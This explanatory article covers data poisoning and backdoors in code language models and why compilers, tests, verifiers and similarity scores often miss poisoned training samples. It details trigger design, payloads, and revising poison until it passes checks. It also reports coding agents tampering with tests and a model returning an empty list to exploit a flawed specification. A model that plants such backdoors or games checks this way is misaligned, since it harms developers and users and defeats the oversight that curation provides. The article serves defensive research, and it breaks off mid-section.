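# Why poisoned training code passes quality checks

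## Poisoned training code and the checks it has to pass

Code models are language models that write, complete, repair or inspect computer programs. Companies and research groups train them on enormous collections of programs, most of which come from public websites where anyone can post. An attacker can post altered programs on these sites and, if a collector picks them up, teach a model a hidden behaviour. The model works normally until its input contains a particular feature, and then it produces something harmful. Security researchers call the method data poisoning and the hidden behaviour a backdoor.

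People who collect training code discard duplicates and broken files, and the more careful ones also compile the programs, run them and have them reviewed. Poisoned programs can still pass these checks. The reason depends on what each check measures and which part of the training example is harmful.

### From a public website to a trained model

Training usually has two stages. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 68 papers, describes both. In pre-training, the long first stage, software splits files into tokens (roughly, words and symbols) and feeds them to the model. At each position the model gives a probability for every possible next token, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it consists of, to make the actual next token more probable. For a file with tokens x₁ to x_T, the optimiser lowers the loss −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t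 | x₁ … x_{t−1}). Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. These examples are often pairs, such as a buggy function and its repaired version, or a function and the label "defective".

If some feature of the input reliably goes with some output in the training data, learning that link lowers the loss, whether a thousand honest programmers or one attacker put it there.

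Collections of training code are too big for anyone to read. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* holds code from 224 million repositories (project folders) on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and its index lists 43.9 billion files. The cleaned version for training has about 4.9 trillion tokens, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a news account of the release.

To spread poisoned code, an attacker can publish a repository, offer changes to a popular project, post snippets on a developer forum, or inflate a repository's stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*). Stars matter because when several files are nearly identical, Hugging Face keeps the one from the repository with the most stars for its training set. *UltraData-Code* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues,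 2026) also ranks near-copies by stars first, and keeps about half of each group. Stars are easy to fake. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) shows a malware repository with 111 stars, at least 109 of which are suspected to be fake.

An attacker can also bypass data collectors by fine-tuning an open model on poisoned data and publishing the result as a useful product. This is the scenario in *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), and Chen and colleagues call it model poisoning. Checking collected data does not protect against it, because the attacker runs the training.

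### Trigger, payload and the two rates

Suppose a model that flags defective functions is trained on 20,000 functions, each labeled "defective" or "not defective". An attacker picks 20 of the defective functions, adds the same small if-statement to each, and changes their labels to "not defective". The body of the if-statement would print a word, but it never runs because the condition is always false.

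Each of the 20 altered examples is a poisoned sample. The if-statement is the trigger, the input feature that activates the hidden behaviour. The false verdict "not defective" is the payload, the harmful output that the trigger produces. The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that the attacker altered, here 20 in 20,000, or 0.1%. A tester measures the attack success rate by adding the trigger to defective functions from outside the training set and counting how often the model returns the false verdict. If it does so for 900 out of 1,000 functions, the rate is 90%.

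*Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, 2020) defines a backdoor as an operation t that puts the trigger into an input x, paired with an operation r that turns the correct output y into the output the attacker wants. For a model F, the success rate is the probability that F(t(x)) = r(y) on examples drawn from the same source as the training data. The paper also explains why the obvious remedy, deleting dead code (code that never runs) before training, can fail. Compilers can delete only the dead code they recognise, and the industrial compiler clang cannot tell that sin(x) < −2 is always false, even at its highest optimisation setting.

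An attack's success rate needs to be compared with a baseline, since a clean model misses some defects too. Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, poisoned 0.1% of a defect detector's training set, at most 21 of 21,854 functions, and reached a success rate of 70.7% with an always-false conditional as the trigger. Very few samples can therefore be enough to change a model's behavior, but an unpoisoned model already scored 56.7%, so the poison accounts for only 14 points of that rate.

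### A backdoor in a model and a backdoor in a program

In the older computing sense, a backdoor is logic hidden inside a program, such as an extra password that always opens the login page. Someone who reads the program closely enough can find the lines responsible. A backdoor in a model is a learned association stored in the weights, so there are no such lines to find, and it shows only in the model's output when the trigger is present.

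The model's backdoor can still put a flaw into a program through a developer who uses the model. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes a website built with Flask, a Python toolkit. A developer starts a function that fills in a page template and lets the model finish it. A clean model suggests Flask's own function, which guards against hostile text typed in by visitors. If the trigger is present, the backdoored model suggests a different call that skips this protection. Both suggestions are valid code and suit the context. If the developer accepts the unsafe one, the website has a security hole that doesn't need the trigger, because the trigger only affects what the model writes.

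Someone who relies on a backdoored defect detector can also end up shipping a flawed program, even though the detector writes no code.

Some poisoning uses no trigger. Yan and colleagues include attacks whose samples pair ordinary contexts with an insecure completion. The resulting model generates the insecure code for anyone doing that sort of task.

### Where the harm sits

The defect-detector example uses behaviour-preserving poison. Each function does exactly what it did before, including its original bug, and the harm lies entirely in the label. The Flask case uses payload poison, which puts the bad logic in the program itself, because the attacker needs training files that contain the unsafe call.

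A compiler or test suite is correct to pass behaviour-preserving poison, because the program is as good as the original, and better tests would pass it too. When payload poison passes, the check has missed something in the code that a better check might have found.

Some cases are less clear-cut. Lee and colleagues also attacked a code-repair model, whose training examples pair a buggy program with a fixed one. They added a trigger to the buggy program, making it behaviour-preserving poison, and replaced the fix with a patch containing an infinite loop. A collector could catch this attack by running the patch. Chen and colleagues describe an attack called Covert, which places insecure code in documentation strings. This is payload poison, but compiling and testing cannot detect it because documentation strings are text that never executes.

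The two kinds also threaten different data. A raw file from a repository has no label to falsify, so behaviour-preserving poison mainly threatens fine-tuning sets. Even there, the attacker must control what the program is paired with, so a collector who takes programs from the public but works out the labels independently prevents much of this poisoning.

### What a pipeline checks, and in what order

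A data pipeline is the series of steps that turns a raw collection into a training set. Checks that take little time or compute generally run early and cover the whole collection.

| Check | The question it answers |
|---|---|
| Deduplication and similarity scores | Is this file nearly the same, in wording or in meaning, as another one? |
| Compiler or parser | Does the text obey the rules of the programming language? |
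| Test suite | Does the program give the expected results on the inputs that the test's author chose? |
| Static analyser, which searches code without running it | Does the code match a known bad pattern? |
| Verifier, which works by proof | Does the program satisfy its specification, a formal statement of what it must do, for every possible input? |
| Review | Does the code look right to a reader, human or machine? |

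None of these questions is about what a model will learn from the sample.

How many of the table's checks a collector runs depends largely on the size of the collection. For *The Stack v3*, *Fresh Data for Coding Models* describes filters for licences, near-duplicates, personal data and simple features of the text, such as line length and the share of letters. None of these filters compiles or runs a file, and Hugging Face warns that the collection may include malicious code. Tu and colleagues began with about 192 million repositories and had 3.98 billion files left after cleaning and deduplication. They then used learned scores, including one for code quality, to select files in 11 languages. Since 92.26% of the Python files met the quality threshold, a neatly written poisoned file would very likely meet it too.

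Developers check smaller and more specialised datasets more closely. In *InCoder-32B* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues built a model for industrial code such as chip designs and embedded software. They filtered by licence, removed personal data, and deduplicated at four levels: exact copies, near-copies, copied repositories, and overlap between sources. They then tidied the remaining files and recompiled them. For fine-tuning, they built 2.5 million samples and validated the solutions by running them in the environments that working engineers use. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) reports checking the syntax of every sample, using a separate tool for each language. *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025) describes deduplicating by similarity, then parsing the code and running selected samples, and then having three language models score the instruction data for relevance, formatting and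 correctness.

Developers can search training code for known bad patterns at scale, though they may not find much. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) scanned its data with an antivirus program and removed 59,442 files out of 654 million, or 0.009%. Such a scan looks for the signatures of known malware, but a poisoned sample need not be malware, since its purpose is to be learned from in training.

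Verifiers are the least common of the six checks, because someone has to write a specification first. They are used mostly where failure has serious consequences. Yang and colleagues used feedback from formal verification engines for some of their training data. STBack instead uses a verifier's feedback to attack industrial controller code.

In deduplication, a high similarity score counts against a file, which may be dropped as a copy. Elsewhere, people take high similarity to known good code as reassurance. When a poisoned file closely resembles its benign original, deduplication may keep only one of them, possibly whichever has more stars.

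### Three conditions for surviving curation

Drawing on earlier work, Lee and colleagues name three properties a poisoned program needs to survive curation. It must compile, or parsers will reject it. It must keep the observable behaviour of the original program, or tests and reviewers will catch it. And its trigger must be rare in natural code, or ordinary inputs will set the backdoor off.

Rarity is the only property that no check in the table measures. It matters after training, because a common trigger would make the model misbehave for everybody and expose the attack. It also makes the backdoor easier to learn. Ye and colleagues pick patterns that are uncommon in public code, so that each pattern appears almost only with the false label. However, a rare pattern is a statistical anomaly, and many defences look for such anomalies.

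Behaviour-preserving poison with a trigger has to meet all three conditions. The conditions for payload poison are slightly different. The program must still compile wherever the pipeline compiles code. Its added logic means it can't fully preserve the original's behaviour, but it only has to match the original on the inputs the tests try and avoid the patterns the static analyser checks for. These requirements can be easy to meet, as the unsafe Flask call shows. Yan and colleagues note that it differs from the safe version only in its security guarantees, so a test that fills in a page with ordinary text should still pass.

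Payload poison doesn't need a rare trigger either. Some attacks have no trigger at all, and Tran and colleagues deliberately chose a common one. Their trigger is a popular Python formatting style that many developers' tools apply automatically, so the backdoor activates without anyone inserting the trigger by hand. When the surrounding code was in that style, their best poisoned model wrote code with an input-validation flaw in 95% of cases.

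They trained that model themselves, however, and their samples never had to pass a collector's checks. Formatting would be a fragile trigger in collected data. Ye and colleagues rule out triggers made of whitespace or line breaks because automatic formatters "fix" them. Yang and colleagues normalised the formatting of their files before training, which would probably have erased differences in style.

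## What compiling, testing and verifying a program can prove

Compilers, test suites and verifiers all examine the program itself, so a collector would use them to look for payload poison, where the bad logic is in the code. How much each can catch depends on what passing it proves, and a very small function can show the differences.

Take a function that limits a 32-bit integer to the range 0 to 100. It turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 100 into 100, and leaves the rest alone. In symbols, f(x) = min(100, max(0, x)). Now alter it so that for one input k, a number far above 100, it returns 0 in place of 100. Call the altered version g. It agrees with f on all but one of the 2³² possible inputs, roughly 4.3 billion. The change is harmless, but it has the form of payload poison: correct behaviour almost everywhere and a wrong result under one rare condition. (The input k belongs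 to the program. A model trained on g would have a trigger of its own, somewhere in the model's prompt.)

### What a pass establishes

If g compiles, its text follows the language's grammar and its types fit together. The function takes a 32-bit integer and, if it returns at all, returns a 32-bit integer. The same is true of f, and of a function that always returns 7. Python leaves most type checking until the program runs, so a syntax check shows only that the code follows the grammar.

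Testing checks a program's behaviour, but only on chosen inputs. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a test suite as a finite list of pairs (xᵢ, Yᵢ), where xᵢ is an input and Yᵢ is the set of correct outputs for it. A program p passes if p(xᵢ) is in Yᵢ for every pair, so a pass does not show that p is correct on any other input.

Testing g is unlikely to reveal the fault. If a tester draws n inputs at random, the chance that k is among them is 1 − (1 − 2⁻³²)ⁿ, which is close to n/2³² while n is small. A million random tests therefore have about a 0.023% chance of finding the fault, or 1 in 4,300. A 50% chance takes about 3 billion tests. Choosing the inputs by hand doesn't help much either, because k is not among the values a careful tester would try. Those are −1, 0, 100, 101 and the largest and smallest integers, where honest mistakes cluster.

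A coverage tool, which records the lines that the tests execute, could expose the special case if it has its own line, because the tool would list that line as never run. But many unpoisoned programs also contain lines that tests never reach, such as those that handle errors, and a small number of inputs can run most of a program's lines. In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) generated about 246 tests per problem for a benchmark of 1,006 programming problems, and those tests ran 99.60% of the lines.

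Verification covers every allowed input without running the program. The verifier needs a specification, which usually has a precondition, stating which inputs are allowed, and a postcondition, stating what must be true of the output. Together they define a set R of permitted input-output pairs. If the verifier accepts a program p, then (x, p(x)) is in R for every allowed input x. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) explains that the verifier translates the program and its specification into logical statements and passes them to a solver, which tries to prove them for all inputs and all paths through the code.

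Passing these checks does not prove that the program does nothing else. A version of f that also wrote each input to a file would compile, return the right numbers in every test and satisfy any specification that covers only the result. Specification languages can also express restrictions on side effects, but someone has to write those restrictions.

### A verifier is as strong as its specification

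Suppose the specification for the limiting function is "the result is between 0 and 100". Every path through g, including the path for k, returns a number in that range, so a verifier correctly proves that g satisfies the specification. If the specification is instead "the result equals min(100, max(0, x))", the proof fails at x = k, where g returns 0 but the formula gives 100, and the verifier rejects g.

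There are many specifications in between:

| Specification | Verdict on g | Another function that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement on the result | Accept | Any function of the right type |
| Result between 0 and 100 | Accept | One that always returns 7 |
| Result between 0 and 100, and equal to x when x is already in that range | Accept | One that returns 50 for every input outside the range |
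| Result between 0 and 100, and never smaller for a larger input | Reject | One that always returns 7 |
| Result equal to min(100, max(0, x)) | Reject | None |

An incomplete specification can still rule out an altered program if it happens to constrain the altered point, but it is hard to know in advance that it will. For example, requiring only that results never fall as inputs rise rules out g, because g returns 100 for 100 and 0 for the larger number k.

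The range specification permits 101 results for each of the 2³² inputs, so 101 to the power 2³² functions satisfy it. Only f satisfies the full specification, which permits one result per input. An attacker who knows that a collector will verify against the range specification can pick any of the other functions that satisfy it.

As with tests, a stronger specification is no help against behaviour-preserving poison, which still computes f.

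The full specification for the limiting function is one short formula that nearly repeats the program. Larger programs need much longer specifications. In the benchmark that Xie and colleagues built, the longest program has 334 lines, the longest specification 220, and the longest proof 1,769.

### How often specifications fall short

Several groups measured this in 2025 and 2026, mostly because language models had begun to write specifications along with code. Misu and colleagues collected 14,936 specifications of Java methods that a verifier had accepted. Language models wrote most of them, and two older tools wrote the rest. Of the full set, 22.7% had no postcondition, so the verifier had confirmed nothing about the method's result. The rate varied with how the specifications were generated; it was 2.6% for one family of prompts and 35.7% for another.

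A postcondition can be too weak to rule out wrong outputs, as the range specification shows. The same researchers tested each specification against real runs of the method, which it should accept, and against altered outputs, which it should reject. Only 35.6% of the verified specifications accepted most of the valid runs and rejected most of the wrong outputs. In one example, which is very close to g, the method swaps the case of a letter. The model's postcondition requires only that a lowercase input produce a capital letter, so a method that turned every lowercase letter into Q would satisfy it.

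Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Verified but Vacuous*. They reproduced a published system in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and ran it on a standard set of 164 Python problems. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the samples. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a definition in a separate specification. The gap between 99.1% and 1.9% somewhat overstates the problem. The example in the system's prompt had no postcondition, so the model may have copied its form, and a sensible postcondition written directly into the method would not count towards the 1.9%.

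Their own system avoids that fault by rejecting any program whose postcondition doesn't refer to the specification. Even so, among samples in which every component had passed, 11.48% failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems and 14.82% on another. Weak specifications are the obvious possible explanation, but the figures can't prove it, because errors in the tests or in translating Dafny to Rust could also cause these failures.

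A model can also exploit a faulty specification that looks complete. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gives an example in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, where the task was to sort a list and remove duplicates. The specification required the result to be in order, and required a number to be in the result exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the result. An empty list always meets the second requirement, because no number is in it or occurs once in it, so both sides of the condition are false for every number. The model returned the empty list for every input, and Lean accepted the proof.

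Models are worse at writing specifications than programs. In tests by Xie and colleagues, GPT-5.5 scored 97.51% on writing code and 57.16% on writing specifications. Agarwal and colleagues had six models turn 581 competition problems into specifications for Verus, a verifier for the language Rust. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a specification that passed all their tests for 77.8% of the problems, and the other two closed models did so for 51.1% and 57.8%. These results are from May 2026, and newer models may well do better. But the gap between the two skills was large. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote correct Python for 153 of 187 problems whose specifications it had got wrong.

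Some specifications are also so strict that they reject correct programs. *CodeSpecBench* (2026) found that the most common fault in specifications for single functions was being too loose. Gemini 2.5 Pro's specifications accepted all the correct behaviour in 88.0% of tasks but rejected all the incorrect behaviour in only 54.6%. For tasks set in whole repositories, those figures were 30.8% and 53.0%. A collector who filtered code with specifications like these would throw away a lot of good code and still let bad code in.

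Empty specifications may be less of a worry than weak ones, because a tool can easily spot an empty one. When *Re:Form* (2025) sorted 115 failures of a model trained to write Dafny, 60 were specifications weaker than the reference version, and only 4 were trivial. Weak specifications are harder to spot because they read like real ones. GPT-5.3-Codex, judging its own specifications, approved 49 of 191 that Agarwal and colleagues had shown to be wrong. People miss them too. After experts had reviewed the specifications for their benchmark, Xie and colleagues ran them against deliberately wrong outputs and found 60 postconditions that let some through. One, for a problem about finding positions in a list, allowed −9 and −8.

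Checking a specification against wrong outputs takes little effort, and it works on unintentional mistakes. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 in which the verifier accepted the program every time, while test cases exposed the wrong postconditions. Like any test, though, this check can only reveal errors on the inputs someone tries. A single wrong output, such as 0 for the input 500, is enough to show that the range specification is too loose, but the flaw in a nearly complete specification that makes an exception for k will only show up if someone tries k.

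The specifications in these studies were weak by accident, but an attacker could look for weak ones deliberately. In some collected files the attacker would write the specification too, because Dafny and Verus programs include it in their source code. Both languages also have constructs that make the verifier accept a statement without proof. Xie and colleagues ran Verus in a mode that forbids these constructs, and anyone collecting training code would need to do the same.

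### Why no tool can answer for every program

A tool that checks programs for hidden behaviour needs some specification of what people asked for, because hidden behaviour is behaviour that nobody asked for. If the manual said that the input k means a broken sensor and must produce 0, then g would be correct and f would have the bug.

Even if somebody settles what the program should do, no general tool can tell, for any given program, whether it does that. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem is about properties of what a program computes, rather than how its text looks. Unless every program has the property or none does, no procedure can correctly decide in all cases whether a program has it.

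No tool can always tell whether a program ever returns a wrong value for the limiting task, because such a tool would solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. For any program A with a fixed input, we can build a program t that returns the correct limited value for every number except k. Given k, t first runs A and, if A finishes, returns 0, which is wrong. So t returns a wrong value exactly when A finishes, and a tool that could always detect wrong values could also determine whether A finishes.

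The theorem rules out any tool that is always right about every program. Narrower questions may still be answerable, and collectors can narrow the question in several ways.

Restricting the programs can make exhaustive testing possible. If a function takes one 32-bit integer, depends on nothing else and always finishes, a computer can try all 2³² inputs and be certain to find k. At a billion calls a second, this takes about four seconds. With two such integers as input, the same computer needs about 585 years. For programs with a fixed amount of memory, the question is decidable in principle, though the answer may take very long to compute.

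Collectors can also ask a program's author for a proof. Finding a proof may be arbitrarily hard, but checking a finished one is mechanical. Or they can discard every program that the tool cannot prove correct. The programs they keep will then meet the specification, but they will also lose correct programs that the tool failed to prove. The best prompting techniques that Misu and colleagues tried produced a verified specification for 68.3% of the methods in one benchmark and 37.6% in another, so a collector who relied on them would lose a large part of an ordinary collection. The theorem does not apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether a file contains a call to a particular function. Any verification aimed at logic bombs, code that lies inactive until some condition holds, has to narrow the question in ways like these.

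In practice, tools fail well before they reach the limit set by Rice's theorem. Clang does not recognise that the condition sin(x) < −2 is always false, and neither does JBMC, a verifier for Java, according to Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi. Yet the condition is easy to decide, because a sine never falls below −1.

### When the attacker can run the check

An attacker can check a program privately before submitting it, because compilers and many analysers and verifiers are free to download. If a tool reports errors, the attacker can use the messages to revise the program and try again. STBack does this with a compiler and a verifier.

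Bayes' rule gives the effect on a dataset. Let π be the share of collected samples that are poisoned, s the share of poisoned samples that pass the check, and b the share of benign ones that pass. Then the share of poison in the accepted data is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)b).

In a hypothetical example, 1 sample in 1,000 is poisoned and the check accepts 90% of benign code. Out of a million samples, 1,000 are poisoned, and the check accepts 899,100 of the 999,000 benign ones.

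| Share of poison that passes | Poisoned samples accepted | Poison in the accepted data |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 0.02% |
| 90% | 900 | 0.10% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0.11% |

If poison passes 20% of the time, the check cuts its share of the data to less than a quarter of what it was. If poison passes as often as benign code, its share stays the same. If the attacker revises every poisoned sample until it passes, the check removes only benign code, so poison makes up a larger share of the accepted data than of the original collection. The difference between a poison share of 0.02% and one of 0.11% could matter, because Lee and colleagues measured a backdoor at a poisoning rate of 0.1%.

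Revising code until it passes need not take long. If each new version had an independent 20% chance of passing, the attacker would have an 89% chance of at least one pass in ten versions and a 99% chance in twenty. Real revisions aren't independent. Error messages speed up the process by pointing to the line that needs changing, but a fault shared by every version could block them all.

The same thing happens outside code verification. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) found that harmful training data revised against a screen eventually passed it. The screen was one of several defences.

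Coding agents also produce such passes by tampering with the tests or writing code that works only for the tested cases. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested whether models could detect these tricks in 517 synthetic records of agents at work, about half of which contained them. The best model, GPT-5.2, reached a detection score of 63% when it could compare several records side by side, and 45% when it saw them one at a time. So a collector can't rely on a model to work out from the record how a program passed.

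Checks are still useful against a determined attacker because they take effort to get past and limit what the attacker can submit. A revised program can pass and still do its harm only if the check doesn't rule out the harmful behavior. For example, no revision of g can satisfy the full specification and still return 0 for k. Checks also improve the data by catching honest mistakes, which don't adapt to the verifier as attackers do. In *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025), 79.8% of the programs that the verifier accepted were correct, a much higher share than among all the generated programs.

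A check stays useful for longer if the attacker cannot run it. Suppose the collector adds a private check to the public one, and the private check passes 20% of poisoned code and 90% of benign code. The attacker has revised all the poisoned code to pass the public check but cannot test it against the private one. If the two checks reject benign code independently, the share of poisoned code falls from 0.11% back to about 0.025%.

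Agarwal and colleagues offer some evidence that hidden tests catch errors that visible tests miss. Their models could revise each specification as often as time and budget allowed, using three sample tests that all checked whether the specification accepted valid cases. GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications passed the full set of these acceptance tests for 77% of the problems, but only 58% when the researchers added hidden tests that checked whether the specifications rejected invalid cases. The drop came from a lack of feedback on rejecting invalid cases, not from deliberate cheating.

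A check is hard to keep private because publishing the finished dataset reveals which files passed, and an attacker can submit many variants and see which ones are included. Poison revised to pass a public analyser may also pass a private one that looks for similar patterns. Secrecy also doesn't help if the check is ineffective. For example, a million random tests miss g more than 99.9% of the time, whether or not the attacker has seen them.

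## What similarity scores measure and what they miss

A similarity score requires a second program to compare with, but no test inputs or specification. Researchers who design poisoning attacks often report a high score as evidence that their code looks benign. Others use the same scores to grade a model's output against a known good solution. These scores measure how much two programs have in common, and a poisoned program can be nearly identical to its original.

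### Counting tokens

BLEU, which researchers introduced in 2002 to grade machine translations, counts the short runs of tokens that two texts share. For each run length n from 1 to 4, let pₙ be the share of the candidate's runs that also occur in the reference text. Then

BLEU = BP · exp(¼ (log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + log p₄)).

This is the geometric mean of the four shares, multiplied by a brevity penalty BP. The penalty is 1 if the candidate is longer than the reference, and e^(1−r/c) otherwise, where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the candidate.

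A small addition lowers similarity scores only slightly. In Python, the special case in the altered limiting function g is one line, "if x == k: return 0", which has eight tokens if the line break counts as one. Adding a line of that size to a 200-token function produces 208 tokens, of which 200 match the original, so the overlap is 200/208, or 96%. BLEU is slightly lower because the new line also interrupts a few runs of matching tokens. If nothing in the new line matches the original, the shares of matching runs of one, two, three and four tokens are 200/208, 198/207, 196/206 and 194/205, and BLEU is 0.954.

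These figures would be the same whether the eight tokens printed a greeting or skipped a password check. The score rises with the length of the function. The same line leaves an overlap of 71% in a function of 20 tokens and 99.6% in one of 2,000, so an attacker can get a higher score by picking a longer function.

The effect also occurs in ordinary use. *Quality evaluation of Tabby coding assistant using real source code snippets* (2025) compared original files with versions that an AI assistant had partly written. Scores were more consistent for whole files than for the generated parts alone, largely because unchanged code dominated the whole-file scores.

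### Syntax trees and data flow

BLEU can give a high score to code with a serious logical error, so Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, combined it with three other terms:

CodeBLEU = α · BLEU + β · BLEU_weight + γ · Match_ast + δ · Match_df.

The second term is a token match that gives extra weight to the language's keywords, such as "return". The third compares syntax trees, which represent how the parts of a program nest, such as an assignment inside a loop inside a function. Match_ast is the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the candidate, ignoring names. The fourth term compares data flow, a list of which variables get their values from which others. Match_df is the share of the reference's data-flow entries that also occur in the candidate. *Out of the BLEU* (2022) gives the suggested weights as 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4.

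The CodeBLEU paper gives the example of a function that averages an array. If its last line returns x when it should return y, the result is wrong, but the BLEU score is still 95.47 out of 100 and the syntax-tree match is 100. The data flow changes, which is why Ren and colleagues included data flow in their metric.

An attacker who only adds code may avoid even that penalty. Match_ast and Match_df both divide by the number of items in the reference, and if the reference is the benign original, the poisoned version still contains nearly all of those items. Only the subtrees that enclose the new line change. Extra data flows don't lower the score unless they change how the variables are numbered. The two terms, which together carry 80% of the weight, can therefore stay close to 100.

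Changing a single number can also make code unsafe. *CoQuIR* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two functions that create encryption keys, one with a default length of 2,048 bits and the other with 1,024, which is too short to be safe. Swapping one whole number for another doesn't change the shape of the syntax tree or the flow of data between variables.

Another approach is to compare whole trees by edit distance. If TED is the smallest number of nodes that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn tree T₁ into tree T₂, the normalised similarity is

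1 − TED(T₁, T₂) / max(|T₁|, |T₂|),

where |T| is the number of nodes. Adding eight nodes to a tree of 200 gives 1 − 8/208, which is 96% again.

Similarity scores depend heavily on the method used to calculate them. *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (Farhad and Dass, 2026) describes a security patch that changed about 10 nodes in trees of 74 and 75 nodes. Ten edits should give a similarity of about 0.87, but the paper's whole-tree calculation counted 60 edits and gave 0.20, because it replaced entire branches around the change. Comparing only the changed region gave 0.91. Across the paper's patched functions, the whole-tree score averaged 0.27, the local score averaged 0.82, and a simple overlap of nodes averaged 0.94.

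Whichever method they choose, edit distance is the same in both directions. Closing a security hole and reopening it therefore get the same score.

### Learned embeddings

"Semantic similarity" usually refers to embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network computes from a program. The network's training gives related programs vectors that point in similar directions. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors X and Y:

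cos(X, Y) = X · Y / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖).

It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

A small change can also get lost in this score, even though its name suggests that it captures what a program does. Farhad and Dass, for example, get a program's vector by averaging the vectors of its tokens. Let X be the average for the 200 original tokens and Z the average for the eight new ones. The altered program's vector is (200X + 8Z)/208. Even if Z is as long as X and perpendicular to it, so that the new line has nothing in common with the rest, the cosine between the original and altered programs' vectors is 200/√(200² + 8²), or 0.9992. Real models are more complicated because each token's vector also depends on the tokens around it.

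Farhad and Dass compared vulnerable C and C++ functions with their patched versions, using 3,789 pairs from PrimeVul, a dataset of real vulnerabilities. The average cosine similarity was between 0.977 and 0.999 for all five models they tried. *Watch Out Your Industrial Copilots* (2026) reports that STBack's poisoned controller code has over 95% semantic similarity with benign code, but the vulnerable functions from PrimeVul also scored above 95% on average when compared with their fixes.

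Training adds to the problem that averaging causes. Developers train many embedding models for search, which places a description near code that fulfils it and far from unrelated code. A request for a function that creates encryption keys fits both the 2,048-bit and the 1,024-bit version, so this training does little to separate them.

Geng and colleagues tested search models on 42,725 queries, each with good and bad code. They measured how often a model scored the good snippet above the bad one, which would happen half the time by chance. Even the leading models among the 23 tested frequently failed to separate buggy or insecure code from sound code. Training on labelled pairs of good and bad code raised this accuracy by up to 20–30% without making the search results less relevant, so the training objective seems to be part of the cause of these failures.

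*GraftyVul* (2026) provides similar evidence. It transplants real vulnerabilities into new programs and tests whether embeddings can match each program to the vulnerability it came from. The score is the chance that a related pair is rated more similar than an unrelated one, so guessing would score 0.5. On raw code, CodeBERT scored 0.382 and the Titan embedding 0.797. The best result, 0.939, came from simple word statistics on summaries of the vulnerability written by a language model. Such summaries help only if the model identifies the flaw, which is hard to do in poisoned code.

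### Wrong code can outscore right code

Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, tested four scores on three kinds of Python pairs. Some were slow and fast programs that do the same thing, and some were solutions to different problems. For the third kind, they used a tool that makes tiny changes to a program, and kept altered copies whose output differed from the original's on all of the roughly 1,000 inputs they tried. These are the average scores:

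| Score | Same behaviour, written differently | Different problems | Near-copy, different behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| CrystalBLEU, which ignores runs of tokens common to most code | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| CodeBERTScore, which compares embeddings | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| CodeScore, a model trained to predict whether programs behave alike | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.98 |

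The broken copies score higher than the correct rewrites, so any cut-off that accepts a typical rewrite will also accept a typical broken copy. You would miss this if you compared only the first two columns, where all four scores look sensible.

Dristi and Dwyer also looked at 1,000 pairs of equivalent programs. A measure of behaviour should give every pair the same score, but CodeBLEU and CodeBERTScore tended to give higher scores to pairs that looked more alike. Their rank correlations with surface similarity were 0.87 and 0.88, where 1 would mean exactly the same ordering.

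Newer embeddings haven't solved this. *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) tested token, tree and embedding scores, including one from a Qwen3 embedding model, and found that all failed to identify programs that behave similarly but look different. *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (2026) summarises a study by Nikiema and colleagues, which tested scores including some produced by large language models and found that several were high for code with different meanings.

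Training can help with ordinary mistakes. When Dristi and Dwyer retrained CodeScore entirely on pairs chosen to be misleading, its average error on new pairs of this kind fell from 0.46 to 0.07. However, the labels came from running each pair on 1,000 to 2,000 generated inputs. The functions f and g would almost certainly agree on all of those inputs, so they would be labeled equivalent.

### Two studies of poisoned code libraries

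Some coding tools search a library of existing code for a relevant example and add it to the model's prompt. An attacker who gets vulnerable code into the library can affect the output without interfering with the model's training. Two studies of such attacks measured similarity and got results that seem to conflict.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, built a library of about 12,000 secure functions from real projects, each with a request describing what it does. For each request, they added up to nine matching vulnerable functions. A search model then picked one function from the library as an example for the language model that wrote the code. Another language model judged whether the result was vulnerable. In manual checks, its judgments were 72% to 84% accurate, depending on the programming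 language.

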